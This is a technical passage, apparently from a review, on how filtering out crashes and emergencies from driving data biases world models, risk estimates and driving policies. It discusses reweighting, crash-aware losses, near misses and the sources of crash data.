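Suppose a fleet drives 100 million km and has one emergency every 10,000 km, for a total of 10,000. The developer keeps only the data from selected drivers, who cover 3% of the distance and have emergencies at a tenth of the fleet's rate. The 3% matches the share of owners who meet Li Auto's standard. These drivers have 30 emergencies in 3 million km, whereas a random 3% of the driving would have contained 300. To collect 10,000 emergencies with the same filter, the fleet would have to drive more than 33 billion km.

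The remaining emergencies are also of a different kind. Suppose that nine in ten of the fleet's emergencies result from the driver's own mistakes, such as following too closely, and that the selected drivers never make these mistakes. They still meet other people's mistakes as often as anyone, once every 100,000 km, so those mistakes cause all 30 of the remaining emergencies. The training data then has examples of avoiding a car that runs a red light, but none of recovering after braking too late.

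Thirty emergencies are also very few to learn from. If they are spread evenly over ten types, such as a skidding car or a child in the road, there are three of each. The policy might learn to copy what those particular drivers did instead of learning a general response.

Removing bad drivers can also distort risk estimates, even though the remaining drivers' crashes stay in the data. The probability of a crash after an action depends on what the driver does next. An attentive driver who follows closely may notice brake lights early and stop in time, while a distracted driver at the same distance crashes. If the recordings don't show who was paying attention, a model trained only on attentive drivers will underestimate the risk of close following in ordinary traffic. This matters most when the model has to predict what other drivers will do, because not all of them are careful.

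Filtering clips from the whole fleet, rather than filtering drivers, would preserve far more recovery data. If half of the 10,000 emergencies show good driving, the developer keeps 5,000, including good recoveries by people who are usually careless. But someone would have to find and grade those clips, while filtering drivers takes only one decision per person. A developer could combine the two, using selected drivers for routine driving and good clips from the whole fleet for emergencies.

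### When reweighting can repair the bias

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by weighting each remaining item in inverse proportion to its chance of being kept. If a developer keeps one in ten recordings of motorway driving, each one kept counts ten times. The weighted totals are correct on average if the developer knows every recording's chance of being kept and none of those chances is zero.

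Reweighting can restore the original mix of actions in the emergency example. The outcome filter kept 300 of the 500 braking recordings (60%) and 100 of the 500 swerving recordings (20%). Weighting each remaining braking recording by 1/0.6 and each remaining swerving recording by 1/0.2 brings both totals back to 500. This would be useful for simulating how ordinary people drive, but it also undoes the filter's benefit for the cloned policy.

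The same weights can't restore the crash risk, because every remaining recording ended safely and adds zero crashes to the total, whatever its weight. To give crashes more weight, the developer would need at least some of them in the data.

Keeping a small random sample of crashes would solve this problem in principle. Suppose the developer in the car-following example keeps a quarter of the 208 crashes (50 from close following and 2 from keeping back) and gives each a weight of 4. The weighted totals are again 200 and 8. But the estimates are less precise, because they depend on fewer crashes.

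*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this imprecision. If each of *N* observations has a crash probability of *p*, the relative error of an unbiased estimate of *p* is at least about 1/√(*Np*). *Np* is the expected number of crashes, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 crashes. In the car-following example, cutting the crashes from 200 to 50 raises the error for close following from about 7% to 14%. Cutting them from 8 to 2 raises the error for keeping back from 35% to 71%. Li and colleagues estimate the crash probability at one in a billion to one in a million per time step, so even a very large dataset may contain too few crashes for a precise estimate.

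A developer who needs to save storage should therefore discard routine driving first. Keeping all 208 crashes and a random 1% of the safe encounters would leave about 10,200 recordings out of a million. With each safe encounter weighted by 100, the risk estimates would be almost as precise as those from the full data.

Reweighting is less useful after a driver filter. Giving each of the 30 remaining emergencies a weight of 333 makes them count as about 10,000, but the data still contains only 30 events. Reweighting also can't restore emergencies caused by drivers' own mistakes, because none remain. The weights may also be wrong if the filter depended on something the recordings don't show, such as how attentive each driver was.

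Many public datasets have no labelled crashes or near misses to reweight. Li and colleagues list nuScenes, KITTI, Argoverse 2 and the Waymo and Lyft datasets as examples. A researcher could look up crash rates for similar roads, but Li and colleagues note that police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. Even a complete count would not show how closely each driver was following the car ahead, so the researcher could not use it to compare the risk of following closely with the risk of keeping back.

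A company that deletes recordings of its own crashes could avoid part of this loss by keeping a log of what it deleted. If the log lists 200 crashes where the driver was following closely and 8 where the driver kept back, anyone with the filtered data can calculate the exact crash risk of each behavior. But the log contains no images or movements, so a world model still could not learn from it how a crash develops. For that, the company has to keep the recordings. It can store them in a separate training set for the world model so that the policy does not learn to copy them.

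## Do driving models trained without crashes misjudge danger?

If a world model is trained without crashes, it should predict that dangerous approaches end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests this on dashcam videos of real accidents. Two existing world models usually left the crash out of their predictions, even when it was half a second away. In a separate study, a language model without access to crash reports made the opposite mistake and rated many acceptable manoeuvres as dangerous. Driving policies trained on routine recordings often hit another vehicle after detecting it in their way.

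### Predicting a crash half a second ahead

The two existing world models, Vista and GEM, take a camera image and a planned path for the car carrying the camera, and generate video of the next few seconds as seen from that car. The researchers took 100 accidents from MM-AU, a collection of crash videos filmed from inside cars, and started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. The models received the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move.

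The researchers also trained a model of their own, which they call a neutral world model, on routine driving from nuScenes and accident videos from MM-AU. They kept the test videos out of its training. Half a second before impact, the three models performed as follows:

| Model | Crashes predicted, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval | False crashes in 50 uneventful dashcam clips |
|---|---|---|---|
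| Vista | 9 | 5% to 16% | 1 |
| GEM | 12 | 7% to 20% | 1 |
| Neutral world model | 86 | 78% to 91% | 4 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 scenes. Vista and GEM also missed most of the crashes from the earlier starting points, which matter more in practice because a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop even under hard braking.

The false-alarm rate of 8% (four false crashes in 50 clips) is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%. On 100 uneventful nuScenes clips, no model had a false-alarm rate above 1%.

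Even a low rate of false crashes would be a problem if a car braked for every predicted crash. Each generated video covers about four seconds, so an hour of driving contains about 900 of them. A rate of 8% would mean about 72 false crashes an hour, and 1% would mean about nine. The dashcam figure may be too high for ordinary driving, since its clips come from shortly before the crashes in the same videos. The researchers also use the model to compare possible paths rather than as an alarm, and a false crash affects that comparison less if it appears on every path.

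### How the generated videos avoided the crash

The researchers sorted the crash-free videos by what prevented the collision. Most often, the camera car left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common group, the other vehicle kept pace with the camera car so the gap never closed, or the video froze or degraded. These two groups made up nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the remaining crash-free videos, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished.

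In one real accident, a van crosses in front of the camera car and the two collide. In Vista's video the van disappears, while in GEM's the camera car stops. In another accident, the camera car hits the car ahead. In Vista's video the two cars stay the same distance apart, and in GEM's the car ahead accelerates away.

Any of these videos could mislead a planner. If the planner uses the world model to predict what will happen if the car keeps going, and the video shows the car braking instead, the planner would rate the dangerous path as safe based on an outcome that only braking could produce.

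People decided by eye whether each video contained a collision and, if not, how the car had avoided it. They saw the videos in random order and did not know which model had made each one, which reduces the risk of bias. The paper doesn't say how many people did the labelling or how often they agreed. A light contact between two blurred cars can be hard to judge, but disagreements over such cases are unlikely to explain the difference between 12 and 86.

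### Was the footage simply unfamiliar?

Besides crashes, the neutral model's training data included ordinary dashcam footage from the same collection as the test. Of its 15,639 training clips, 6,194 showed crashes from MM-AU and 1,745 showed uneventful driving from the same source. Vista and GEM may have done badly partly because the test footage differed from their training footage.

The paths could also have caused problems. MM-AU does not record where the camera car went, so the researchers estimated its path from the video. The neutral model learned from paths estimated this way, while Vista may have had difficulty following them, which would explain why its camera car so often left the path. This explanation is weaker for GEM, because the researchers estimated the paths with GEM's own published software.

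The neutral model's training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. This alone could make it better at predicting how vehicles move, whether or not the data included crashes.

To separate these effects, the researchers would need to train the same network on nuScenes and only uneventful clips from MM-AU. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes such a model. The researchers did train a version without the extra weight on road users, but they reported only how closely its generated vehicles followed prescribed paths, not how many crashes it predicted. The experiment looks feasible, since they already have the clips and the full training took 187 hours on eight graphics processors.

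The neutral model predicted crashes in 8% of the uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 86% of the real accidents, so it had not merely learned that dashcam footage ends in a crash. But this result concerns only the neutral model and can't show why Vista and GEM failed.

Vista and GEM might also predict a dangerous approach correctly but be unable to generate images of the impact, because they were trained without any crashes. The test on accident videos can't distinguish this from a wrong prediction about the approach, since the labellers looked for a visible collision. Two other experiments are more informative because they measure the gap between vehicles.

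### Choosing between two paths

In these experiments, a world model generates a video for each of two possible paths. A program scores the videos for safety, progress and comfort, and the path with the higher score is selected. The program also estimates how close the car comes to other road users. If the gap shrinks to half a metre or less after *t* seconds of a four-second video, the program multiplies the path's score by *t*/8, so coming that close after one second removes seven eighths of the score.

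The first experiment used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. Two driving policies each proposed a path in every scene. The researchers picked scenes where one path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale and the other scored below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would give an average score of 0.959. Choosing with the neutral model's videos gave 0.783, and choosing with Vista's gave 0.637.

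If the worse paths scored between 0 and 0.2, these averages mean the neutral model led to the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so Vista's videos were only a little better than that.

NAVSIM's recordings don't come from dashcams, so unfamiliarity with dashcams can't explain Vista's lower score. But paths also lose points on the benchmark for leaving the road, and the paper doesn't report how many of the bad paths led to a collision, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with recognising danger. The choice was also unusually clear, because the researchers left out scenes where both paths were good, bad or in between.

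The second experiment used a research van in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. In six trials, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the van's path while a human driver approached at low speed and then braked. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing, the presence of snow and whether the dummy came from behind a parked car. From each trial they picked five moments before the dummy started to cross and five during the crossing. At each moment, the two options were to continue or to brake, and the human driver's choice counted as correct:

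| Model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model's three errors were all decisions to brake just before the dummy moved, whereas Vista's were decisions to drive on towards a crossing pedestrian. In one example, continuing scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's video, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the neutral model's. In another of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at a constant distance although the van was supposed to be moving towards it.

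This is the study's best evidence that Vista misjudges danger. The neutral model had never trained on the van's footage, and a path could lose points even if no impact was visible. Vista therefore failed to show the approach as well as the crash.

The experiment is small, though. The five moments from one stage of a trial show nearly the same scene, so the 60 decisions are closer to six independent observations. The researchers selected the moments by hand, and the van moved at only about 2 to 4 metres per second. No model controlled the van. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one four-second video, far too slow for use in a moving car.

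### A language model that was too cautious

Missing crash data does not always make a model too optimistic. Patrikar and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, to judge 1,275 combinations of a nuScenes scene and a possible action, such as stopping, turning or moving slightly to the left. Human labellers had sorted the combinations into three equal groups: *unsafe* if the action would probably cause a collision, a rule violation or another hazard; *reasonable* if it was safe and a sensible driver would probably choose it; and *safe* if it was legal and harmless but such a driver would not choose it.

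The researchers compared GPT-4o's judgment alone with its judgment after it had received descriptions of similar scenes. Some descriptions came from routine nuScenes driving. Others came from about 1,400 crash reports by the US road-safety regulator, which a language model had rewritten from the point of view of one of the drivers. A search program compared the road layout, the car's own action and the surrounding obstacles to find the closest matches. The table shows how often GPT-4o put an action in the right group:

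| Similar scenes provided | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 72% |
| Routine driving only | 27% | 68% |
| Routine driving and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

With only routine driving for comparison, GPT-4o classified 41% of the reasonable actions as unsafe. When crash reports were added, it recognized nearly twice as many reasonable actions but missed half of the unsafe ones, rating 36% of all unsafe actions as reasonable and, by subtraction, about 14% as safe.

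Each group contained 425 actions, so the crash reports led to about 110 more correct answers on reasonable actions and about 77 fewer on unsafe ones. If both kinds of action are equally common, the reports do more harm than good when missing an unsafe action is more than 1.4 times as bad as misjudging a reasonable one. In driving it surely is, because missing an unsafe action can kill someone, while misjudging a reasonable one usually just delays the car.

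In a more elaborate version, GPT-4o proposed alternative actions and looked up similar scenes for each before judging the original action. The share of unsafe actions that it rated as reasonable fell from 36% to 24%, and it still recognised 53% of reasonable actions.

The study doesn't show what happens when a model trains on crashes, because GPT-4o wasn't retrained and only received different text when it had to decide. The answers counted as correct were also people's opinions, based on an image and a short description, and nobody tested whether the actions would have caused a crash.

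### Why the errors run in opposite directions

Survivorship bias would explain the errors of Vista and GEM. Their training data contains far more narrow escapes than crashes, so they tend to generate an escape even when the vehicles are too close to avoid a collision.

GPT-4o learned from general text, which presumably included many descriptions of accidents and much advice to drive carefully. It therefore associated many situations with danger before it received any driving data. But it could not identify the point at which assertive driving becomes dangerous. Routine recordings did not show that point, because they mostly show drivers keeping their distance. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that without accounts of failure, the model treats almost any departure from passive driving as unsafe.

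Crash reports gave GPT-4o examples of moves that ended in crashes. If the reports described cars moving left into an occupied lane, and the lane in the scene was empty, that difference was a reason to accept the move. But the researchers found that many wrong answers occurred when none of the retrieved reports resembled the scene, and GPT-4o apparently treated the lack of a similar crash as a sign of safety.

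A world model trained on data without crashes can make the same mistake. A collection of 1,400 reports has no close match for many dangerous situations. Patrikar and colleagues expect a larger collection to help. They also suggest prompting the model to consider possible failures when the search finds no similar report, but they tested neither idea.

The two studies also test different things. A world model has to predict what will happen, while GPT-4o had to guess how people would rate an action. A labeller might rate moving left past a parked van as unsafe even if it would cause no collision. The 86% and the 53% therefore can't be compared directly. The studies suggest that the direction of the error depends on what the model defaults to when it has no crash data. Vista and GEM default to predicting safe outcomes, and GPT-4o defaults to general caution.

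### Planners in staged conflicts

A driving policy can also recognise danger and still choose the wrong action. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, tested four policies trained on nuScenes: UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They gave one of the surrounding vehicles in recorded nuScenes scenes a new, aggressive path, such as a sudden cut-in or a pass through the blind spot, and used a video generator to produce the matching camera images.

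The team kept a scene only if the human driver's original path still avoided every collision. A policy that copied the human exactly would therefore have hit nothing. The table shows the share of planned paths that led to a collision, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Policy | Original recordings | Same scenes, generated images | Aggressive vehicle added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
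| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

The generated images alone made the policies slightly worse, so the middle column is the fairest baseline. Compared with that baseline, the aggressive vehicle multiplied the collision rate by about 7 for SparseDrive and 19 for VAD, with the other two policies in between.

In one scene, a car overtakes on the right, but UniAD predicts that it will turn right and doesn't give way. Xu and colleagues think this is because cars in the right-hand lane usually turned right in the training data. If so, UniAD made a mistake about ordinary traffic habits, and more recordings of unusual overtaking could correct it, even if none of them included a crash.

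These tests only checked planned paths against recorded scenes. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) instead ran closed-loop tests, in a simulator that uses 14 recorded nuScenes sequences to create new camera images as the car moves. In each scenario, another vehicle would hit the car after about four seconds if neither changed speed or direction. Each scenario ran 100 times with small random changes. The scenarios resemble the collision-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme.

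UniAD normally includes a correction step, which moves the planned path away from places where the network expects other vehicles to be. The researchers tested UniAD and VAD with and without this step. They also tried a simple rule that used the same networks' detections and braked whenever something was directly ahead and less than two seconds away. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision:

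| System | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The braking rule avoided most stationary vehicles, so the networks had evidently detected them. At distances of 5 to 25 metres, UniAD and VAD detected the stationary vehicle 96% to 100% of the time but still planned paths that led into it. The rule did worse with moving vehicles, because braking can't prevent a collision with an oncoming car in the same lane, and a crossing car may not be directly ahead until it is too late to stop.

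The correction step used the network's own predictions and cut UniAD's collisions with stationary vehicles by more than half. The network therefore had useful information about the danger that its plan did not use. The step is crude because it moves each point of the path separately, and in some runs it steered the car into the other vehicle and sped up just before impact.

Seyam and colleagues found the same pattern in newer policies. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had each detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions in this simulator. Under a stricter definition of detection, the figure was still 92.5% for SparseDrive and 89.3% for DiffusionDrive.

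A lack of examples is a plausible cause. The drivers in nuScenes rarely had to swerve or brake hard for a vehicle in their path. If difficult moments are as rare in its 5.5 hours as in Waymo's driving logs, the dataset contains about six seconds of them. A policy could learn to detect other vehicles from the rest of the data but would have almost no examples of evasive action to learn from.

The design of the policy matters too. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive also learned from nuScenes, yet their collision rates of 28.0% and 37.5% are far below those of the older policies. Most of the improvement came from avoiding stationary vehicles. DiffusionDrive hit these in only about 7% of runs, but it still hit oncoming vehicles in 57% and crossing vehicles in 50%.

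The simulator's images contain errors when another vehicle is very close, and that vehicle follows a fixed path without reacting. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ljungbergh and colleagues trained a policy on crashes or emergencies for comparison. Their results show that policies trained on routine driving handle conflicts badly, but not that the lack of crash data is the cause. For a policy that already detects the other vehicle, recordings of drivers who braked or swerved in time may be more useful than recordings of crashes.

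## The case for training on real crashes and near misses

A driver turning across oncoming traffic has to judge which gaps are long enough. Suppose a developer has thousands of recordings of safe turns into gaps of four seconds or more, a few at three seconds and none at two. These recordings don't show whether a two-second gap is dangerous or just uncomfortable for drivers. Recordings of people who tried it, including those who crashed, would show which. Supporters of training on real failures argue that safe recordings of any kind of driving show only what people normally do, and that developers need recordings of failures to find the limits of acceptable driving.

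An engineer can calculate part of the answer from physics, such as how long the turn takes. The rest depends on whether the oncoming driver reacts in time. Li and colleagues point out that when an obstacle suddenly appears, some people brake hard, some swerve and some freeze, and that this can determine whether they crash. Without recordings of such moments, an engineer has to guess how often people do each.

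Crash recordings also show which mistakes come before a crash. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes MM-AU, the collection of accident videos on which Vista and GEM did so badly. When the cause involved a pedestrian, someone had usually failed to notice another road user. The main causes involving vehicles were speeding, sudden braking and illegal overtaking.

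### Using a crash without copying it

Behaviour cloning would teach a policy to repeat the crash. To avoid this, a developer can use the recording as an outcome label for a risk model. The model receives a situation and an action and puts out a crash probability *r*. The label *y* is 1 if a crash followed within, say, three seconds, and 0 if not. Training minimises

loss = −*y* log *r* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)

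If a crash followed, the loss is 2.30 if the model predicted a risk of 10% and 0.11 if it predicted 90%. The driver's action is an input, so training doesn't reward the model for repeating it. While the car drives, the policy proposes several paths and the risk model helps reject the dangerous ones.

MM-AU has the labels for this, because Fang and colleagues marked when each accident and collision begins and when the accident ends. A risk model also needs recordings of drives that ended safely. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) uses MM-AU alongside BDD-X, which contains 77 hours of real driving in 6,970 videos.

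A crash can also serve as a negative example, which lowers the probability that the policy will repeat the failed action. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, a suitable loss is

loss = −Σ log π(*a*|*s*) over good examples − β Σ log(1 − π(*a*|*s*)) over negative examples

The weight β sets how much the negative examples count. If the policy gives a failed action a probability of 70%, the penalty is 1.20β. At 10% it is 0.11β, and at 0% it is zero. Reversing the sign of the usual cloning loss instead would let the loss fall without limit as the probability approached zero, and training might reduce that loss at the expense of everything else. The formula suits a policy that chooses from a list of actions or paths. For a continuous steering angle, a developer could first divide the range into steps.

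Choosing the negative examples is harder than writing the loss. Take the 1,000 drivers who suddenly found a car stopped across their lane. Of the 500 who braked, 200 crashed, and of the 500 who swerved, 400 crashed. With β = 1 and only these two actions, the policy that minimises the loss is:

| Good examples | Negative examples | Policy brakes | Policy crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 safe recordings | None | 75% | 50% |
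| 400 safe recordings | All 600 crashes | 70% | 52% |
| 400 safe recordings | Only the 400 crashes after swerving | 87.5% | 45% |

Using every crash as a negative example makes the policy slightly worse than ignoring the crashes, because 200 of them count against braking even though braking was the better choice. Someone has to decide which crashes resulted from a bad decision and which from bad luck.

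A negative label should also cover only the part of the recording where the driver made the mistake. A driver looking at a phone may notice the stopped van at the last moment and brake as hard as possible. If a developer marks the whole recording as negative, the policy learns not to brake just before an impact. The mistake came two seconds earlier, when the driver kept going.

### Keeping the sound part of a failed attempt

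A failed recording may also contain good driving worth copying. The most detailed example comes from robotics. In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that a robot arm may grasp a cabinet's handle correctly and then fail to open the door. The reach and the grasp are as useful for training as those in a successful attempt. An earlier robotics project, SayCan, collected 276,000 attempts and kept only the 12,000 successful ones.

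Wu and colleagues first train a network on expert and imperfect recordings together to fill in hidden parts of a recording, reconstruct the visible parts and predict the next action. The network turns each short segment of an imperfect recording into a list of numbers. The program then finds the expert segment with the most similar list and scores the imperfect segment from 0 to 1, with closer matches scoring higher. Segments that score above 0.9 go into the training data for behaviour cloning. Their loss counts for about a tenth as much as the loss on the expert recordings, and higher-scoring segments count for more.

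In one simulated task, the arm had to stack one cube on another. Policies trained only on expert recordings succeeded 80.0% or 81.6% of the time, depending on the network. With added segments, the result depended heavily on the minimum score:

| Minimum score | Segments kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all segments) | 180,000 | 17.2% |
| 0.70 | 35,000 | 43.8% |
| 0.90 | 8,800 | 88.0% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 83.6% |

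The best policy used only about 5% of the imperfect data. Keeping all of it was disastrous, even though low-scoring segments had less weight.

These simulated recordings included some successes, because they came from half-trained programs. A test on a real robot arm used 30 successful and 70 failed human demonstrations for each of five tasks. Adding good segments from the failures raised the average success rate from 39% to 45%. The success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per task, so the six-point gain could easily be chance.

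The method would be less useful for driving. It keeps the segments that most resemble expert recordings, which before a crash are usually the uneventful minutes when the driver stayed in lane. Like Lee and colleagues' weighting, it would give a low score to a skilled correction during a skid. The start of the mistake is also harder to find in driving. If the driver was speeding, the mistake began long before anything looked wrong, so cutting the recording just before the emergency would leave the speeding in.

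### What near misses add

Near misses are far more common than crashes, and Li and colleagues argue that models should learn from both. Their argument uses Fisher information, which measures how well data distinguish between nearby values of an unknown quantity.

Suppose the chance of a crash is either one or two in a million per second of driving. A recording of 100,000 seconds without a crash has a probability of 90% in the first case and 82% in the second, so it barely helps to decide between them. For a crash probability *p*, the Fisher information in one observation is

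*I*(*p*) = 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*))

We measure how precisely the data determine *p* relative to its size by multiplying the information from one observation by *p*². When crashes are rare, the result is almost exactly *p*, so *N* observations contain about *Np* units of relative information. The relative precision of a crash estimate therefore depends on *Np*, the expected number of crashes.

Li and colleagues add that factors missing from the recording, such as a slippery road or a tired driver, reduce the information further. The same visible scene may end in a crash one day and not another, which weakens the link between the model's input and the outcome.

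They propose adding every scene in which a model's estimated crash probability exceeds a chosen threshold, even though no crash followed. If such near misses make up a share α of all observations, they put the relative error at about

1/√(*N*(*p* + α))

In 100 million seconds of driving, a crash risk of one in a million per second and a near-miss rate of one in 10,000 per second would produce about 100 crashes and 10,000 near misses. The relative sampling error would fall from 10% for the crash count to 1% for the near-miss count.

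But this 1% is the error in the combined rate of crashes and near misses. To get the crash rate, a developer must also know the share of these events that end in a crash. The data contain 100 crashes among 10,100 events, so the estimate of that share has an error of about 10%, which cancels the gain in precision. If the developer instead labels near misses as crashes, the model will overstate the average risk by a factor of about 100.

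Near misses are much more useful than crashes for comparing places such as junctions. Suppose one junction has three crashes and 300 near misses in a year, and another with the same traffic has two crashes and 200 near misses. The difference in crashes could easily be chance, but the difference in near misses is far too large for that. The first junction is probably more dangerous, provided that near misses turn into crashes equally often at both, which may not be true if traffic is much faster at the second.

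Li and colleagues themselves warn about this link. A common measure of danger is *time-to-collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Values close to zero clearly mean danger, but researchers disagree about values between 1 and 2.5 seconds, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. Some researchers fit a curve to the most severe near misses and extend it to the point of collision, but the result depends on assumptions about the curve's shape that are hard to check.

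Another weakness of the proposed selection rule is that it relies on a model's own estimate of risk. If the model fails to detect a kind of danger, the rule will not select near misses involving it. A developer could reduce this problem by also using physical signs, such as hard braking or a very small gap, to find near misses.

### Where the recordings come from

Public sources of crash data either cover many crashes in little detail or a few crashes in more:

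| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accident videos, such as MM-AU | Images of thousands of real crashes | Pedal and steering data, exact positions, ordinary driving |
| Official crash reports | Millions of crashes, with place, time and damage | Movements in the seconds before impact |
| Naturalistic driving studies | Continuous recordings of volunteers' own driving | Enough serious crashes |

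MM-AU contains 11,727 videos, which Fang and colleagues took from four earlier collections and from sites such as YouTube and Bilibili. Five volunteers marked the start and end of each accident, and the team averaged their answers. Many videos don't show what happened after the accident because it lasts until the final frame.

Some of the labels are also wrong. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes a video for which the MM-AU label gives the cause as a motorcyclist riding too fast, although he was apparently travelling the wrong way. The label also puts the end of the accident at frame 140, but the motorcycle keeps moving until frame 186. A risk model trained on such labels would learn the wrong cause and timing.

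Removing poor or incomplete videos can shrink a crash dataset considerably. The crash clips for the neutral world model came from only 6,194 of the 8,815 videos in MM-AU's training set (70%), because the rest were of poor quality, too short or missing labels.

Official reports cover far more crashes but in less detail, partly because police officers arrive after the event and can't record how quickly the gap closed. Reports on self-driving cars also lack detail. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes the forms that companies file in the United States as text documents with few details about each incident. Even the most comprehensive datasets on such crashes leave out the exact time, the speed at impact and the movements beforehand. New European rules require a data recorder in cars with higher levels of automation, but it does not capture the car's path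 or surroundings in detail.

Naturalistic driving studies, such as the 100-Car study, record far fewer crashes. The largest in Li and colleagues' survey is SHRP 2, which followed 3,100 American drivers over 33 million miles between 2010 and 2013. It recorded 1,000 to 2,000 crashes, most of them minor, or roughly one every 16,500 to 33,000 miles. Many of the recordings are missing some sensor data. The major advantage of these studies is that they include uneventful miles, so researchers can work out how often a given situation ends in a crash.

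Li and colleagues compare nine public datasets of real traffic. Only two contain labelled crashes, and both have only video, one from public clips and the other from surveillance cameras.

### Why companies don't share their crashes

Companies that test or sell self-driving systems could fill this gap, because their cars record crashes with full sensor data. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, mostly carmakers and self-driving companies, about why so little of this data becomes public.

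The interviewees all saw benefits in sharing data. One described different companies' self-driving cars recording the same San Francisco Bay Area streets over and over. Most interviewees already blurred faces and had other ways to protect people's identities, so they did not see privacy as the decisive obstacle. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may partly be an excuse for not sharing.

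The interviewees worried mainly about what competitors could learn from the recordings. The events a company chooses to save show how it defines danger, and the format and labels give clues about its sensors and networks, including unreleased ones. The recorded failures also show where its system is weak. One interviewee called data "the new gold" because the company that solves a problem first can be first to market.

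These collections are also expensive to make. Raw recordings come without labels for dangerous moments, so staff have to define such moments and then search for them. One company had 600 to 700 people labelling data in the United States. Companies that spend this much have little reason to give the result to a rival.

Liability is another deterrent. One interviewee said that many rare events involve illegal behaviour by drivers, such as using a phone. If a carmaker published these recordings, other customers might refuse to be recorded. This would do more harm to companies that depend on fleet data than to those that hire their drivers.

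The researchers found the twelve interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common each reason is across the industry. Most of the interviewees were also engineers and researchers, who may give legal and privacy problems less weight than a company's lawyers would. Still, none reported using crash or near-miss data from outside their own companies to design a driving system, so each company learns mainly from its own failures.

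One interviewee's company was working on *federated learning*, in which each participant trains a shared model on its own recordings and shares the resulting changes to the model but not the recordings. This would protect the recordings, but companies would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous event, and the interviewees said there was no standard definition. Aviation already has standard formats for incident reports and rules against punishing the people who file them.

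### Correcting for too many crashes

Crash collections have a selection bias too. Every video in MM-AU shows an accident, so a model trained mainly on such videos will overestimate how often driving ends in a crash. Someone also had to record, keep and post each video, which people are less likely to do after a minor collision.

Such a collection can't even show which conditions are dangerous without ordinary driving for comparison. About 6.5% of MM-AU's videos were filmed in rain. That would mean rain raises the risk of an accident by about a third if it rains during 5% of all driving, but lowers the risk by more than a third if it rains during 10%.

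A developer can correct a risk model's estimates if the training data mix crashes and safe driving in known proportions. The calculation uses odds, the probability of a crash divided by the probability of no crash. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a crash in a given scene are

odds = (share of crashes / share of safe cases) × (how common the scene is in crashes / how common it is in safe cases)

Adding crashes to the training data changes the first factor but not the second. To correct the model's odds, we divide by the first factor in the training data and multiply by the first factor on the road:

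corrected odds = model's odds × (real crash odds / training crash odds)

Suppose half the training cases are crashes, so the training odds are 1. On the road, one case in 10,000 is a crash, so the real odds are 1 to 9,999. A 50% warning has odds of 1, which become 1/9,999, or a probability of 0.01%:

| Model's warning | Odds before correction | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.01% |
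| 90% | 9 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.98% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 50% |

The correction never changes the order of the warnings, so a planner that only looks for the path with the lowest risk would make the same choice without it. A planner that weighs safety against delay needs the corrected figures. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a crash, as in the car-following example, and 1 for needless braking. If braking always prevents the crash, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.01%, which is what a 50% warning means after correction. A car using the raw figures would also brake at a 1% warning, when the real risk is only about one in a million.

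### When the correction fails

The formula works only if the crashes in the training data are typical of real crashes. Suppose that 10% of real crashes involve a motorcycle, but that people are four times as likely to post a video of a motorcycle crash as of any other crash. Motorcycles then appear in 31% of the crash videos. Even after the correction, the model's odds are about three times too high when a motorcycle is involved and about 23% too low otherwise. To adjust for this, a developer would need another source, such as police reports, that shows how common motorcycle crashes are.

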